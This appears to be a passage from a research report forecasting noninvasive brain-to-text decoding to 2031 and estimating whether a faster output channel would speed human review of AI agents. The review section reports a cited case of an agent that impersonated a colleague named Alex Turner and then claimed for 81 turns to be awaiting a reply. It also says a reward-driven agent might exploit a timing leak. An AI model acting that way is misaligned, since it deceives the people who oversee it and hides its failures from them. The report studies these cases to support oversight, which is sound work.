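| Five recordings per word, with language model | 36.6% |
| Five shuffled recordings per word, with language model | 88.3% |
| Noise, with language model | 97.1% |
| Old joint decoder, five recordings per word, with language model | 79.4% |

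Predictions from the recordings alone or the language model alone are right about a quarter of the time, but predictions that combine the two are right nearly two thirds of the time. Their errors differ because the recordings help most with verbs and the language model helps most with grammatical words. Combining the old joint decoder with the language model gives worse results than using the language model alone.

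The measured gain depends on the baseline. Noise is worse than no input because it steers the language model away from likely sentences. Five recordings reduce the WER by about 60 percentage points compared with noise, but by only 37 compared with the language model alone, and one recording reduces it by 8. The language model alone is the fairer baseline because a user could run it without wearing sensors.

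The core sentences were also easy for the language model to guess, because its prompt described a patient making a short request to hospital staff and about two thirds of the sentences begin with "Can you". The recordings contributed more on another 100 sentences, which had more varied openings and were harder to guess. On these, the language model alone had a WER of 91.8%. One recording per word reduced this to 76.3%, and five reduced it to 44.8%.

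Jayalath and Parker Jones compare their best result with the 25.6% WER of the 2021 implant by Moses and colleagues, which had a 50-word vocabulary and was tested on 50 sentences. But the implant's user was trying to speak, while SimpleB2T decoded words that someone heard. SimpleB2T was also given the timing and number of the words, and it had 66 hours of training recordings from the same listener. Even with these advantages, it got only 26% of the core sentences completely right.

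An interface could supply the missing timing by having users attempt one word at a time while a separate program detects each attempt. Users could repeat each word to provide the extra recordings. A reviewer would need 30 attempts to send "do not delete the backup files", five for each of the six words. The reviewer would also be imagining the words, which usually produces weaker brain responses than hearing them. Jayalath and Parker Jones say that their method is not yet a practical interface and that the next step is to extend it to imagined speech.

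### Which results survive

Brain2Qwerty version 1 processes neighbouring windows together, so the rhythm of typing could in principle have helped it. It passes the timing test, though, because its accuracy fell almost to chance on synthetic signals with the same timing. Version 2 works without keystroke timing, so this leak doesn't apply to it.

The basic finding of d'Ascoli and colleagues holds, since their word decoder still beats guessing on isolated windows, but most of the advantage of joint decoding on natural speech does not hold up. Their report that accuracy rises with more averaging also needs re-examining. Jayalath and Parker Jones point out that averaging several occurrences of a word gives a better estimate of its typical duration, which can improve a decoder that relies on timing. More training data could help in the same way, by giving the network more examples of each word's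 duration. Forecasters should therefore not use these accuracy curves to predict the gain from more brain data.

Jayalath and colleagues' *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* reported better-than-chance text scores, but these are also uncertain because the method added a language model to word classifiers of the affected type. Timing alone can produce scores above chance. The result may hold up, but it needs the synthetic-signal test.

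The flaw also affects the information scores for LibriBrain100 and Armeni in the comparison by Jayalath and colleagues, since the synthetic signal matched real MEG on both datasets. The published LibriBrain100 score, at 25.8% accuracy, is 0.237 bits per word, or 2.4% of the information in broad spoken English. By Wolpaw's formula, the isolated decoder's 9.5% accuracy conveys about a sixth as much information as 25.8% does. Scaling down the published score by that ratio gives about 0.04 bits per word, or 0.4%. That is close to the 0.3% for MEG-MASC, the weakest MEG dataset in the comparison, though that score came from a different model.

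SimpleB2T scores higher, at 1.4% with one recording per word and 6.4% with five. The 6.4% would be the best noninvasive score in the comparison, above the 3.6% for fMRI, but it amounts to 1.3% per recording, slightly less than a single recording achieves. Repetition makes the output more accurate without adding information per recording. Both figures also include help from a language model whose prompt identified the sentences as hospital requests. When the prompt was only "Sentence:", the WER for five recordings rose from 36.6% to 55.2%, so the system would probably do worse on ordinary conversation or comments about agent logs.

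The next set of published scores may have the same problem. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) invited teams to classify words from the LibriBrain100 recordings, with the joint decoder as the model to beat on the main listener. That decoder ranked the right word in its top ten, out of 50 candidates, 73.2% of the time. Submissions opened in July, two months before the paper on the timing flaw appeared, and closed in October. A team could beat the joint decoder by making better use of word timing, so the winning scores should not be added to a trend line until someone runs the synthetic-signal test on the winning models.

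## Projecting decoding accuracy and equipment to 2031

One way to project a decoder's accuracy is to measure how it improves with more training recordings, then ask how many hours people are likely to record. Several groups have found that the improvement is log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data adds about the same amount:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\log_2 h$$

Here h is the number of hours of recording and b is the accuracy gained each time h doubles. If going from 10 hours to 20 adds five percentage points, so does going from 20 to 40, and from 40 to 80. Each five-point gain therefore takes twice as much additional recording as the one before.

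The broadest evidence comes from decoding the brain activity of people looking at pictures. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) combined eight public datasets totaling 498 hours of EEG, MEG or fMRI from 84 volunteers. They trained decoders on growing portions of the data to predict a vector describing each picture, and measured how well the predictions from a single viewing correlated with the true vectors. The correlation rose log-linearly with the amount of data and did not plateau. It improved steadily with more hours from the same person, but adding people helped little. Doubling the number of EEG volunteers from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by only 0.004, which could be chance.

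Banville and colleagues also estimated the cost of recording, and what each sensor would achieve with $131,200, their estimate for the most expensive dataset. (3T and 7T are the strengths of the fMRI magnets, in teslas.)

| Sensor | Cost per hour | Slope of the curve | Projected correlation for $131,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | $263 | 0.045 | 0.12–0.20 |
| MEG | $550 | 0.064 | 0.21 |
| 3T fMRI | $935 | 0.048 | 0.12–0.17 |
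| 7T fMRI | $1,093 | 0.075 | 0.36 |

Each extra hour of recording improves decoding accuracy more with MEG than with any other equipment except the strongest fMRI scanners, which cost twice as much per hour. EEG comes close to MEG's accuracy for the same money, but the user would have to sit through twice as many hours of recording.

### More hours or more people?

Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained five networks on four EEG datasets, one of imagined movements, one of sleep and two of normal and abnormal clinical recordings. Adding new people helped more than recording each person for longer. Once the training data included enough people, recording more than two minutes of imagined movement or one night of sleep per person added almost nothing.

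Brain2Qwerty version 2, Meta's MEG decoder for typed sentences, also gained from more people. According to *Text Without Typing*, the median word error rate (WER) was 66.5% when the researchers trained on one participant at a time and 47.8% when they pooled all nine. (The 47.8% is hard to reconcile with version 2's average of 39%. The four best participants would have to average 28% or less, when the best of all managed 22%. The comparison may have used a simpler version of the system.)

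Part of the disagreement comes from whom the studies tested. Mauricio and colleagues tested their networks on people who were not in the training data. A network trained on only a few people will do badly on a new person, and more hours of data from the same few people won't help much. Banville and colleagues tested on the people they had trained on, so a decoder could benefit from having learned each person's signals well.

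Decoding accuracy also depends on the task. Deep sleep produces slow rhythms over much of the head, which a network can learn quickly. Pictures are far more varied, and the fine patterns they produce differ between brains. Typing is probably between the two in difficulty. Sentences vary greatly, but people press the same keys with mostly the same fingers, and the brain's map of the hand is broadly similar across people, so one typist's recordings can help decode another's.

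The sensor seems to matter less. Marquardt and colleagues recorded 49 hours of EEG from one person reading silently and found log-linear gains with no sign of saturation, although EEG might be expected to level off early because the skull blurs it. They also describe a study by Sato and colleagues with 175 hours of EEG from one person reading aloud. The decoder in that study picked the right segment out of 512 candidates 48.5% of the time, and its accuracy collapsed when the researchers cut the data to about three hours. Reading aloud moves the jaw, though, so some of that signal may have come from muscles.

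An hour of recordings from another person is still less useful than an hour from the user, though the user's hours are scarcer. Pooling gave Brain2Qwerty nine times as much data, so it should have helped even if each hour from other people was much less useful. Özdogan, Landau and colleagues (2025) note in *LibriBrain* that models trained on many hours from one person often beat models trained on the same total hours spread across more people.

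### Extrapolating version 2's data curve

*Text Without Typing* gives two approximate points on version 2's curve. With 20 hours of training data, the encoder had a character error rate (CER) of about 50%, and with 90 hours, about 25%. Going from 20 to 90 hours takes log₂(90/20) = 2.17 doublings, so each doubling removed 25/2.17 = 11.5 points:

$$\text{CER}(h) = 25 - 11.5\,\log_2\frac{h}{90}$$

This is the error rate before the language model corrects the text. The final WER at 90 hours was 39%. To turn one into the other, suppose that they fall in proportion, so that halving the encoder's CER also halves the final WER. A WER of 20% then requires a CER of 25 × 20/39 = 12.8%, and a WER of 10% requires 6.4%. Solving for the hours gives

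$$h_{20} = 90 \times 2^{(25-12.8)/11.5} \approx 190, \qquad h_{10} = 90 \times 2^{(25-6.4)/11.5} \approx 275$$

The straight line must bend eventually, because it reaches zero errors at 405 hours. A power law is more realistic. Each doubling then removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, 27% for a curve through these two points, rather than the same number of points. Mauricio and colleagues used power laws with a floor, an error rate that no amount of data can remove. For one kind of data, that curve is

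$$\text{CER}(h) = c + A\,h^{-\alpha}$$

where c is the floor, and A and α set the height and steepness of the curve. All four curves in the table pass exactly through both published points.

| Shape of the curve | Hours for 20% WER | Hours for 10% WER |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (log-linear) | 190 | 275 |
| Power law, no floor | 380 | 1,700 |
| Power law, floor at 5% CER | 510 | 12,000 |
| Power law, floor at 10% CER | 1,200 | Never |

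A word error rate (WER) of 20% looks achievable on every curve. Collecting 190 hours of data from nine participants would take 21 hours each. Even 1,200 hours would cost only about $660,000 at $550 an hour, though it would require either a larger group or about 130 hours from each of the nine. Reaching the 10% target could require three times the present data, or it could be impossible.

An error floor near 5% is plausible because participants in the first Brain2Qwerty study hit the wrong key on 3.9% of keystrokes, and a decoder that tracks finger movements will reproduce those mistakes. The language model could correct many of them, so the floor for the final text might be lower.

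Other assumptions affect the estimates less. The Decoder gives the encoder's final CER as 28% rather than 25%, and using that figure raises the straight-line estimates to about 230 and 375 hours. The WER might fall faster than the CER, because a language model can repair an isolated wrong letter more easily than a garbled word. But the errors cluster, and the worst stretches may improve last.

Meta suggests that more data alone could further narrow the gap with implants. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports a WER of 1.6% for one user of a typing implant. If the straight line held, noninvasive decoding would match that with about 380 hours of recording. On the power law without a floor, it would need about 92,000 hours, more than ten years of continuous recording. The gap is likely to narrow on either curve, but whether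 it closes depends on the trend beyond 90 hours, where the data end.

All these hours are hours of real typing. The curve offers no estimate for someone who only imagines it.

### Adapting to a new user

A reviewer won't spend months training a decoder. Özdogan and colleagues recorded a single listener over 95 sessions averaging 34 minutes. At that length, collecting 80 hours of recordings would take one session every working day for 28 weeks.

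*LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath et al., 2026) tested how much 80 hours of MEG recordings from one person could improve decoding for others. The team started with MEG-XL, a network pretrained on about 300 hours of MEG from 800 people, and fine-tuned it on about 40 minutes of recordings from each of 32 new listeners. The task was to rank 50 candidate words. Adding those 80 hours to the training data raised the new listeners' accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

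The researchers then used all the training data from 12 of the new listeners, half from another 10, and a quarter (about 10 minutes) from the remaining 10. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that calibration might take less time, but each group contained different people, so the comparison could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

Some of the 15 points may come from the word-timing leak that inflated other decoders' scores, because MEG-XL uses windows cut at the start of each word and processes 2.5 minutes of recording at a time. A timing shortcut would need very little calibration and would transfer perfectly between listeners, since word durations come from the narrator and not from anyone's brain. Until someone repeats the test with synthetic signals, a forecaster can't tell how much of the 15 points came from brain activity.

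Accuracy for new users is low. Mantegna and colleagues' paper on the 2026 competition reports that the baseline decoder conveyed 0.220 bits per word for the main listener. For the 32 others, without using the main listener's data, MEG-XL's first choice was right 6.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, and it conveyed 0.014 bits per word, or about one bit every 70 words. The competition also includes eight people with no training data, the closest test of a device that a reviewer could put on and use without training it first.

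Pretraining reduces the amount of data a new user must record at first but may not raise the accuracy they eventually reach. *MEG-XL* (2026) reports that when each person had contributed little data, the pretrained network did better than an ordinary supervised decoder for most amounts of training data. On the 52-hour LibriBrain recordings, the two were level up to about 2.5 hours of training data, after which the supervised decoder did better.

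### What more data cannot fix

More recordings improve the decoding software but not the sensor. MEG would still need a scanner that costs about $2 million and a room shielded from outside magnetic fields. The room is harder to do without than the scanner because Earth's magnetic field is hundreds of millions of times stronger than the brain's.

A helmet of optically pumped sensors could replace the scanner. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes a live test in which people spelled words by looking at flickering targets, and such a helmet averaged 97.7% accuracy. The test shows that the sensors work in real time, but good EEG systems do about as well on the same task for far less money.

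A helmet might not need as many sensors as today's scanners, since The Decoder reports that Brain2Qwerty version 2 worked almost as well with half the sensors. Helmets with more channels are also being developed. *Towards a 384-channel magnetoencephalography system based on optically pumped magnetometers* (2025) describes work toward such a helmet, compared with 306 channels in the scanner used for LibriBrain. These helmets could cost less than scanners and let the wearer move, helped by coils that cancel stray magnetic fields. But an employer would still have to build a shielded room for the reviewer to work in.

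EEG has the opposite problem, with convenient equipment and a poor signal. Dry electrodes avoid the gel that makes a conventional cap slow to put on. Marquardt and colleagues used 19 of them. Their decoder ranked the words from 512 presentations and put the right one in its top ten an average of 6.7 percentage points more often than a shuffled baseline did. Removing the four electrodes nearest the visual areas cut that gain by about a third, so some of the signal probably reflects how the words looked on the screen, which wouldn't help decode a thought.

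For fNIRS, more hours of recording would improve estimates of how each patch of cortex responds but would not remove the delay. Denser caps capture more detail but are less convenient. The cap used to identify film clips had about 500 light sources and detectors, and each needed a path through the wearer's hair.

The largest gap is between the tasks researchers can record easily and the one a reviewer would want. Marquardt and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Csaky and colleagues that tested five words using EEG, conventional MEG and optically pumped sensors. When participants read the words silently, decoders were right 30–40% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When participants imagined the words, accuracy was essentially at chance with every decoding method tried.

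Implants can decode imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so the information exists in the cortex. It is still unclear how much of it reaches sensors outside the skull. The LibriBrain100 team is collecting recordings of inner speech, which should give a better answer than more recordings of people listening to audiobooks.

### AI agents and the pace of recording

AI agents already help improve decoders. The Decoder reports that Meta's researchers had three agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to lower version 2's error rate by editing its code and running experiments. The agents found several useful changes, including shorter prompts for the language model and hiding some of its inputs during training. These changes improved results for every participant and clearly beat a standard optimisation method. On a more open-ended task, the agents' extensive edits crashed most of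 the computing jobs, and engineers chose the final settings themselves. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this failure is a poor guide to what they will be able to do by 2031.

Version 2's data curve allows a rough comparison between better software and more recording. Replacing the old language model with a fine-tuned one cut the WER from 43% to 39%. On the straight-line fit, the same improvement would have taken about 13 more hours of recording. A change that halved the encoder's errors would have the same effect as about 100 more hours. Agents can test hundreds of software changes in the time it takes to record a volunteer typing for one afternoon.

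The evidence is mixed on whether better software helps most where the signal is noisiest. In the picture experiments, deep networks roughly doubled the scores of simple linear decoders with EEG but raised them by only 10–20% with fMRI. In the typing experiments, however, a better network helped MEG far more than the noisier EEG. An agent can only extract information that the sensor picked up, but one rewarded for a lower error rate may exploit another timing leak before anyone notices it, so the checks with synthetic signals will become more important.

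Laboratories can record data faster than the small existing datasets suggest. One MEG scanner used for 30 hours a week would produce about 1,500 hours of recordings a year. Meta has also set up a $5 million fund for open datasets, which would pay for about 9,000 hours of MEG if spent entirely on it. The pace of recording is a much tighter limit for an individual user, and for tasks such as inner speech, where extra hours help little without reliable labels.

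### How earlier forecasts turned out

Facebook's 2017 promise of a cap that would transmit 100 words per minute within two years is a warning for forecasters, because the plan depended on a wearable sensor that did not exist. In 2021 the company dropped the headset in favour of wristbands that read signals from the muscles. Seven years after the deadline, its best noninvasive decoder still needs a scanner. Most of the progress since 2017 has come from better software and longer recordings with types of sensor that already existed.

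Pessimistic expectations have not proved very accurate either. In 2025, Özdogan and colleagues wrote that full noninvasive brain-to-text systems had yet to get below a WER of 100%. They overlooked the fMRI decoder, which had a WER of 92% to 94%. About a year later, Zhang and colleagues reported 39% for typed sentences, which a linear extrapolation from earlier results would not have predicted.

The two misses suggest fairly optimistic forecasts for tasks on which researchers can already record large amounts of data, and cautious forecasts for anything that needs a new sensor or a new source of labels.

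### Forecasts to the end of 2031

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, based on the scaling curves and the record above rather than on an expert survey or a prediction market. Each range covers the estimates that different reasonable readings of the evidence would give.

To count, a result must appear in a public paper, cover at least five people, and be tested on sentences or stories absent from the training data. The system must decode each word or sentence from a single recording and do better than the same system without brain data. If the decoder receives the start times of words or keystrokes, the result must also pass a timing test.

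| Method | Result | By end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, real typing | Average WER of 30% or less | 2028 | 70–85% |
| MEG, real typing | Average WER of 20% or less | 2031 | 70–85% |
| MEG, real typing | Average WER of 10% or less | 2031 | 30–50% |
| MEG, new listener | Right first choice among 50 words at least 15% of the time, after 10 minutes of calibration | 2031 | 30–50% |
| MEG, imagined speech or typing | WER of 50% or less with at least 1,000 words | 2031 | 5–15% |
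| Wearable MEG, real typing | WER of 30% or less in a shielded room | 2031 | 45–65% |
| Wearable MEG, real typing | The same in an ordinary office | 2031 | 3–10% |
| EEG, real typing | Average WER of 50% or less | 2031 | 10–25% |
| EEG, imagined speech or typing | WER of 50% or less with at least 1,000 words | 2031 | 1–4% |
| fMRI, heard stories | Median WER of 65% or less | 2031 | 35–55% |
| fNIRS, single words | Right first choice among 50 words at least 10% of the time | 2031 | 10–25% |

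**MEG.** The 2028 forecast is the safest because all four curves reach a WER of 30% with 130 to 190 hours of data, at most about double the present amount. The main risk is that no laboratory collects and publishes that much data in time. The forecast of a 10% WER is much less certain because it depends on the floor. For new listeners, an accuracy of 15% would exceed the 9.5% that a decoder of isolated words reached with the main listener's own recordings, so it requires better networks as well as better transfer between people.

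The estimate for imagined speech or typing is low because the five-word study produced no result that later work could build on. Implants have shown that the signal exists, and the brain activity behind real typing may partly resemble that of imagined typing, so the estimate is not lower still. If version 2 worked at all on imagined typing, even with a WER of 80%, this estimate should rise sharply.

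Wearable MEG helmets already work for live spelling, and half the usual number of sensors is nearly enough to decode typing. Decoding typing with a helmet in a shielded room therefore mostly requires someone to run the experiment with enough participants. Doing it in an office would also require cancelling the magnetic fields from lifts, cars and wiring well enough to detect brain signals that are millions of times weaker.

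EEG decoding of typing starts from a character error rate of about 65%, which a better network barely reduced. But each participant in that study contributed at most about an hour of data, and the longer EEG recordings suggest that tens of hours per person could help considerably. Imagined speech has both the weakest signal and the least reliable labels.

The best median word error rate (WER) for fMRI decoding is now about 80%, and more hours of data per person and better language models should both lower it. Weak demand for lower error rates may limit progress, since groups that use fMRI often try to decode meaning rather than exact words.

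The current fNIRS decoder for single words barely beats guessing, but it was trained on little data. Denser caps and much more data could plausibly raise accuracy to the target, which is only five times the guessing rate. At that accuracy, the decoder would still get nine in ten words wrong, and its output would lag by several seconds.

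## Estimating how much a faster output channel would speed up review

A decoder used as an output channel speeds up only the reporting stage of a review, so its value depends on how much time reporting takes compared with reading, investigating and deciding. Recent studies of people checking the work of coding agents suggest that reporting usually takes a small share of the total time.

### Reading and investigating

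For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent starts, plan the task with it, occasionally watch it work, and review the result afterwards. They talked most about the final review, and their complaints were mainly about reading. One compared an agent's code to somebody else's handwriting, which takes longer to read than your own. Another wanted to change something as small as a font size and first spent "quite a bit of time understanding the code".

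Correcting a coding agent gives the developer more to read, because the agent may change other parts of the code while making the fix, and the developer then has to check all the code again. Sending the correction faster would only make the next round of reading start sooner.

One developer did complain about output, saying it was hard to turn "bits and pieces" of an idea into a coherent prompt in about 15 seconds. Faster text entry wouldn't solve that problem, because the difficulty was in composing the message.

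Investigating can take even longer than reading, because the cause of a failure often comes long before its visible effect. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In a log of 100 steps, a reviewer who notices a problem at step 85 might have to trace it back to step 18.

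Wang and colleagues give an example from an earlier study in which an agent had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner through the company chat. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The end of the log looks harmless, and a reviewer would have to go far back to find the renamed account.

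### What reviewers miss

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

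Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers' records show where the misses happened:

| What went wrong | Misses |
|---|---|
| The participant made no check aimed at a specific requirement | 29 |
| The participant checked for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
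| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A faster output channel could have helped with at most the last four cases, because in the other 39 the participant did not know there was anything to report.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Periods without typing made up 62% of the time on successful tasks and 43% on the others. Multiplying these averages suggests that more than four of the five extra minutes involved no typing. Some of that time may have been waiting for the agent, but much of it was probably reading and thinking.

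The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects, so the miss rate is a poor guide to other kinds of review. It also varied between tasks, with participants fixing the defect 75% of the time in the billing task and 8% in another. The finding that most misses occur before participants have anything to report is more likely to apply elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on how hard a particular defect is to spot.

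### When AI output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had reached only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each reviewer's reading probably increased even more.

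The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

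The time needed to type comments is very unlikely to explain why reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests, because the median reviewer wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, both before and after the increase. A faster output channel would therefore probably not have raised that share. Approving without a comment takes one click, so reporting was already almost instant for half of the pull requests.

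Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI-related code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. People had reviewed only about 50% of these contributors' pull requests before such agents were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

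Developers who use AI for reviews use it more for understanding than for writing. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, while 39–46% used it to draft comments that they then checked.

Making approval easier could make oversight worse, because a reviewer who could approve an action just by thinking "yes" would have one less reason to stop and check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep having to approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper recommends adding deliberate pauses at important points.

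### Calculating the speedup

Let p be the share of review time spent on reporting, and let s be how many times faster the new channel makes that step. If a review used to take one unit of time, the other stages still take 1 − p, and reporting now takes p/s. The number of reviews per hour therefore rises by a factor of

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes that the reviewer does the other stages just as carefully as before.

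A reviewer might take 10 minutes to read an agent's log, investigate and decide, then 30 seconds to report the verdict. The share of time spent reporting, p, is then 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%. If a decoder made reporting instant, each review would take 10 minutes instead of 10.5, a speedup of 1.05. Over an eight-hour day, the reviewer would complete 48 reviews instead of about 46. Cutting the other 10 minutes to 9 would save twice as much time, for a speedup of 1.11.

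At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer would have needed a speedup of about two times to keep reviewing in the same depth. The table shows what share of review time reporting would have to take up for a decoder to provide that speedup.

| Share of time spent reporting | Reporting twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
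| 38% | 1.23 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

The 38% row uses the share of time that participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues spent typing while fixing a silent defect. It is a generous estimate of reporting time, because the typing included instructions to the agent and code for testing its work.

### When corrections take half the time

A decoder would help most when a reviewer writes long corrections explaining what an agent got wrong and what it should do instead. Suppose the reviewer spends five minutes reading, investigating and deciding, then another five typing a 300-word correction at 60 words per minute. Here p is 50%, so instant reporting would double the number of reviews.

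A real decoder makes mistakes, and the reviewer has to fix them. If the correction has N words, the channel produces v words per minute, a fraction e of the words are wrong, and each error takes c seconds to find and fix, the reporting time in seconds is

$$t_{\text{report}} = N\left(\frac{60}{v} + e\,c\right)$$

The table assumes that each error takes five seconds to correct, which is a guess because none of these studies measured correction time. The typing speed already includes time spent fixing typing errors. For dictation, the table uses 160 words per minute and an assumed word error rate (WER) of 5%.

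| Channel | Words per minute | WER | Reporting time | Reviews per hour compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 60 | Already corrected | 5.0 min | 1.00 |
| Dictation | 160 | 5% | 3.1 min | 1.23 |
| MEG decoding of real typing, now | 60 | 39% | 14.8 min | 0.51 |
| MEG decoding of real typing, 10% WER | 60 | 10% | 7.5 min | 0.80 |
| Decoding imagined speech, 50% WER | 160 | 50% | 14.4 min | 0.52 |
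| Perfect, instant decoder | No limit | 0% | 0 min | 2.00 |

Today's best noninvasive decoder would halve the reviewer's output, even if it worked live. There is a 30–50% chance that a decoder will reach a word error rate of 10% by the end of 2031, but the reviewer would still be slower with it than with a keyboard. Decoding real typing can at best match the keyboard, because the reviewer is pressing the keys anyway.

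A decoder of imagined speech could be faster than typing if it were accurate enough. At 160 words per minute, each word takes 0.375 seconds, compared with one second for typing. That leaves 0.625 seconds per word for fixing errors, so if each error takes five seconds to fix, the WER has to be below 12.5%. If each error took only two seconds to fix, a WER of 31% would be enough. But decoding imagined speech or typing with MEG has only a 5–15% chance of reaching even a 50% WER by the end of 2031. The decoder would also have to compete with dictation, which already works with an ordinary microphone.

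AI drafting may reduce the gain from a decoder in this favourable case before any decoder is ready. Suppose the reviewer types a 30-word note in 30 seconds, an AI model expands it into a 300-word correction, and the reviewer checks the draft at four words a second. Reporting then takes 1.75 minutes instead of five, and the reviewer can complete 1.48 times as many reviews in the same time. An instant decoder could save only the 30 seconds of typing, for a further speedup of 1.08 times. AI drafting would save less time if the draft needed many changes.

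### The estimate of 10 bits per second

The last row of the table assumes that the reviewer can output 300 words instantly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that people take in, think about and act on information at only about 10 bits per second, whatever the channel. They count only choices that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses, but not how hard they press it.

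Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. They take a word as five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

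In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with The Transmitter, Meister said that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

Zheng and Meister argue that the fingers are not the bottleneck, citing tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or 65/5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. In a memory contest, a competitor learned the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. Speaking also bypasses the fingers, but at 160 words per minute it conveys only 13 bits per second by the same calculation.

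If 10 bits per second were a strict limit, a perfect decoder would need two and a half minutes for a 300-word correction, and the speedup over typing would be 1.33 instead of 2. At the speed of speech, the speedup would be 1.45, the same as for error-free dictation. Zheng and Meister similarly predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through the high-bandwidth implant he plans, so a telephone would be fast enough.

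Critics question both the number and the conclusions drawn from it. Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts speech at about 40 bits per second. Angle's company, Paradromics, makes implants and has a commercial interest in the debate, but Zheng and Meister's own table gives nearly the same figure, 39, for speech in 17 languages. It also gives 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. The range is therefore about 5 to 50 bits per second, and people may take in information several times faster than they can act on it.

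For speech, much of the disagreement probably comes from how each estimate treats predictable words. Without context, an English word carries 9.77 bits, so 160 words per minute would be 26 bits per second, twice Zheng and Meister's figure. But a decoder that keeps pace with speech delivers 160 words per minute whether speech is estimated at 13 bits per second or 40.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). This objection matters for controlling a robotic limb, but less for review, because a reviewer's verdict is a conscious choice.

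Angle also warns that a slow stream of thought may still require a sophisticated sensor. A speed camera has to take a detailed picture to read a number plate only a few characters long. Similarly, a decoder may need very detailed recordings to extract 10 bits per second. The poor results for open text from EEG support this. A low limit on human output would therefore reduce what a decoder could achieve without making it any easier to build.

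### Confirming what the decoder reads

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much brain activity a device can record, how much a decoder can infer from it, and how much the person can confirm they meant to express. Better sensors and software can greatly increase the first two. Jiang expects the amount a person can confirm to rise much more slowly, because it depends on how fast they form a message, choose it over the alternatives and accept the decoder's version.

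The distinction matters because the brain also represents words that a person doesn't intend to send. Someone may silently read a word, consider it and reject it, or prepare an action and then cancel it. A reviewer who reads "delete the backup files" in a log may be about to forbid the deletion. If the decoder sent those words to the agent as an instruction, the agent could delete files the reviewer wanted to keep.

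Confirming the decoder's output takes time. If a decoder produced the 300-word correction instantly and the reviewer read it through at four words a second, the reading would add 75 seconds and reduce the speedup over typing from a factor of 2 to 1.6. For a verdict of "approve" or "reject", checking and confirming the decoded answer might take as long as pressing a key.

Jiang's argument is theoretical, and confirmation does not always have to be a separate step. People using dictation can watch the words appear as they speak, and a decoder could work the same way. Jiang accepts that software could save time by predicting words and correcting errors before they appear. But a fluent but wrong prediction may be harder to notice, so the reviewer would still have to read carefully.

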